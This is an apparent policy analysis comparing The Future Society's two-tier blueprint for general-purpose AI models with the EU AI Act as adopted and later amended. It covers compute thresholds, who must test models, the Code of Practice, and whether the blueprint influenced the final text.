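The December deal became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Like the blueprint, it places light duties on every general-purpose model and more duties on the most capable ones. The table compares The Future Society's summary of the blueprint with the articles the European Parliament and the Council adopted. "Open" means the summary mentions a subject without enough detail to compare.

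| Feature | Blueprint | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated object | Models, separately from the systems built on them | Models in one chapter, systems in others | Match |
| Number of tiers | Two for models, one for generative AI systems | Two for models, separate rules for systems | Partial match |
| Sorting rule | Generality, approximated by training compute | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission (Article 51) | Partial match |
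| Duties for all models | A subset of the top tier's list | Technical documentation, information for downstream companies, copyright policy, summary of training content (Article 53) | Open |
| Extra duties for the top tier | The rest of the list | Evaluation with adversarial testing, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity (Article 55) | Open |
| Generative systems | A smaller subset of the same list | Separate duties to inform users and mark output (Article 50) | Difference |
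| Open-source models | "Additional measures" | Exemption from two of the four basic duties, except in the upper tier | Open |
| Enforcement | "Additional measures" | The Commission, through the AI Office | Open |

The Act matches the proposal most clearly in separating models from the products built on them. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), the chapter on models doesn't cover even general-purpose systems, which are regulated according to their use, like any other system. A firm that only builds products on GPT-4 therefore doesn't take on OpenAI's duties, which is what The Future Society wanted.

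The blueprint gave generative products a shortened version of the models' list, while Article 50 of the Act gives them separate duties. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and the provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Spain's November draft had put the marking duty on models. The negotiators moved it to systems, which avoided the main weakness of the blueprint's nested scheme.

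Both texts use training compute to estimate capability, but the Act relies on it less. Article 51 keeps the presumption from Spain's drafts that a model above a compute threshold is highly capable. Providers can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The Act is therefore closer than the proposal to Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use compute as a first filter.

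The Future Society also wanted the threshold to be updated over time. The Act allows this, though not quickly. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. In its November note, the Council had earlier listed the threshold among six points on which Spain might have to give up implementing acts, which give governments more say.

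Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) explains that a provider releasing a model under a free and open licence need not write the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, but still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models in the upper tier. This makes sense for safety, since the AI Office can order a provider to withdraw a dangerous model but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

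### Who has to test a model for danger?

The duty to test models changed at every stage of the drafting, in who had to test, how, and with whose help.

The Parliament's Article 28b would have required every foundation model provider to evaluate its model with independent experts, though it set no common method for these evaluations. No later text required outside scrutiny of so many providers.

Spain's text of 28 November still covered every general-purpose model. It would have required providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Common methods would have let a regulator compare developers' results. In exchange, the text dropped the duty to involve independent experts. It mentioned adversarial testing (red-teaming) only in the annex on documentation, which required a description "where applicable". A developer could probably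 have complied by running public benchmarks and recording the scores.

Spain did give outside experts a role on the regulator's side. The AI Office could evaluate a model itself, using remote access and independent experts, if the provider's documents were insufficient or if it was investigating a systemic risk. The final Act keeps this power, which is useful but depends on the regulator deciding to evaluate a model, often after it is already on the market.

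The negotiators then moved Spain's wording on standardised protocols from the lower tier to the upper one. Article 55 repeats that wording and adds that providers must conduct and document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". This is a better duty than Spain's because providers must look for risks, not just measure performance. But it no longer covers most models. Under Article 53, providers in the lower tier must still document the results of their evaluation, but they don't have to carry one out.

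The provider of a specialised model below the threshold, such as the protein model ESM3, therefore has no duty to test it unless the Commission designates the model. To do that, the Commission must first learn of the danger, perhaps from the independent scientific panel that advises the AI Office. It can't rely on the provider, who may never have looked for the danger. The blueprint would have closed this gap if its Type-I subset included testing, but its summary does not list what the subset contains.

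Article 55 also leaves the choice of tester open. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) accepts internal testing as well as independent external testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that fills in the Act's duties, is stricter. Its safety chapter names four risks that providers in the upper tier must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
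- loss of control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Providers that sign the Code also agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable. This commitment, published in July 2025, covers far fewer models than the independent-expert provision in Parliament's Article 28b from two years earlier, and signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign that month.

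A company that doesn't sign a code of practice must show that it complies by other adequate means. Signing gives a company less protection than it would have had under Spain's draft, which gave anyone who followed an approved code a presumption of conformity, meaning that the regulator would start by assuming they had complied. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, confirms that the codes have "limited legal effect" and give no such presumption.

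Even in this narrower form, the duty is unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models. It found none outside the EU that imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

### From adoption to December 2026

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model sets no numerical threshold, so a developer could not easily tell whether it was in even the lower tier. The Commission filled this gap with guidelines on 18 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Per the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

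This answers much of the complaint that Article 28b treated BERT like GPT-4. Training BERT took less than a hundredth of the 10^23 FLOP threshold, so it falls outside both tiers. The guidelines also partly address Google's point about small models. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a smaller variant of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one met the test. This keeps the variant in the lower tier but does not by itself put it in the upper one.

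The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before those powers began. It made many changes to the Act but did not change Articles 51, 53 and 55, so the 10^25 threshold and the duties for models above and below it remain. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as sorting job applications, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties on models, which the 2021 proposal lacked, have therefore taken effect before the high-risk rules that were central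 to that proposal.

The omnibus also gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and it changed who supervises products. The law still separates models from systems, as the blueprint proposed, but the AI Office now has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. The AI Office therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model inside it, while a national authority usually supervises an independent company's product built on the same model.

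The upper tier has grown a great deal since December 2023, when the 10^25 threshold covered two models at most. Stanford CRFM counted eight in August 2024, and the forecast for the end of 2028 is 165. If growth between those dates is steadily exponential, the tier would include about 40 models in December 2026. That figure is an interpolation, and the two sources may define a model differently, but the tier almost certainly no longer consists of just a few exceptional models.

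A crowded upper tier brings back the original problem with Article 28b on a smaller scale, because the same duties apply to a model just over the threshold and to one trained with a hundred times the compute. The Commission could raise the threshold, but the testing duty would then no longer apply to models that fell below it. Another option is to divide the tier, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has called for a third tier.

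### Is the upper tier based on risk?

Some lawyers doubt that the rules for general-purpose models belong in a law described as risk-based. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, published a month after the political deal, examines whether the new tiers depart from the Commission's original design and notes that systemic risks are difficult to match to highly capable models.

The upper tier classifies models by capability rather than by use, as the 2021 scheme did. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and Article 51 places a model in the tier if it has such capabilities. The duties apply even if nobody has identified a possible harm. A provider may contest the classification, but according to Technology's Legal Edge it has to argue from the model's capabilities. A very capable model would apparently stay in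 the tier even if its developer had excellent safeguards.

The critics are right that this is a different kind of rule, and Gstrein and colleagues call it a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance. But like Google's crash-test comparison, the objection has limited force against the testing duty, because nobody has the results until someone runs the tests. The blueprint also inferred risk from capability, so anyone who rejects the Act's upper tier for this reason should reject Type-II as well.

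The criticism applies more strongly to what providers must do after testing. Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without specifying how much risk is acceptable, and the Code has each provider set its own criteria. Two companies could find the same weakness in their models, decide differently about release, and both claim to have followed the rules. When rules are based on particular uses, lawmakers can at least specify what accuracy or oversight each use needs.

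Gstrein and colleagues also count the centralisation of power in a few wealthy companies as a systemic risk, though tests do not measure it. It was one of the blueprint's seven challenges, but Article 55 barely addresses it.

### Did the blueprint influence the text?

In January 2024, The Future Society urged the member states and the Parliament to approve the Act, which it called "a difficult but successful compromise". It praised the testing and cybersecurity duties for models with systemic risk, and the panel of independent experts, but did not claim that its blueprint had shaped any of them.

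This is only weak evidence against the proposal having had influence. A think tank usually wants its supporters to hear about a success, but one that talks privately with officials has reasons to be discreet. Schwab and colleagues' 2026 paper is slightly stronger evidence, because one of its five authors, Caio Machado, works at The Future Society. Its discussion of how the EU came to define general-purpose AI cites the blueprint for a review of 28 academic and policy definitions, not as a source of the Act's tiers.

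Other accounts credit EU institutions with the tiered approach. Aspen Digital, in its history of the rules, attributes it to the Commission. Stanford CRFM, writing during the negotiations, named the Commission and the Spanish presidency as its backers.

The resemblance between the blueprint and the Act proves little about the blueprint's influence, because other proposals resemble the Act too. Stanford CRFM compared the Act with its own 2023 proposal and found the same two-tier structure and many similar criteria for the threshold. The main differences were that Stanford would have sorted models by market impact and that the Act gives outside researchers no right of access to models. The Act is closer to Stanford's proposal than to The Future Society's in letting the Commission consider a model's number of business users when deciding whether to designate it.

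Features of the Act that only the blueprint had proposed would be better evidence of its influence. The most distinctive feature in the blueprint's summary is a single nested list of requirements running from cutting-edge models down to generative products, and the Act does not have one. A duty copied from the blueprint's detailed list, or testimony from a negotiator, would make a stronger case.

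If The Future Society did affect the text, the threshold is a likely place. Its December memo showed that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover no existing model, and negotiators lowered it to 10^25 that month. But anyone with public estimates of training compute could have made the same calculation, and Parliament, which had wanted duties for every foundation model, already had reason to object to a tier that covered none.

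The Future Society may also have helped preserve the tiers in November, when France, Germany and Italy tried to remove them. Its contribution is hard to separate from those of the many other defenders, including Stanford, Open Future and the scientists who signed the open letters. After the Act passed, it kept pressing for changes and published five recommendations for improving the third draft of the Code.
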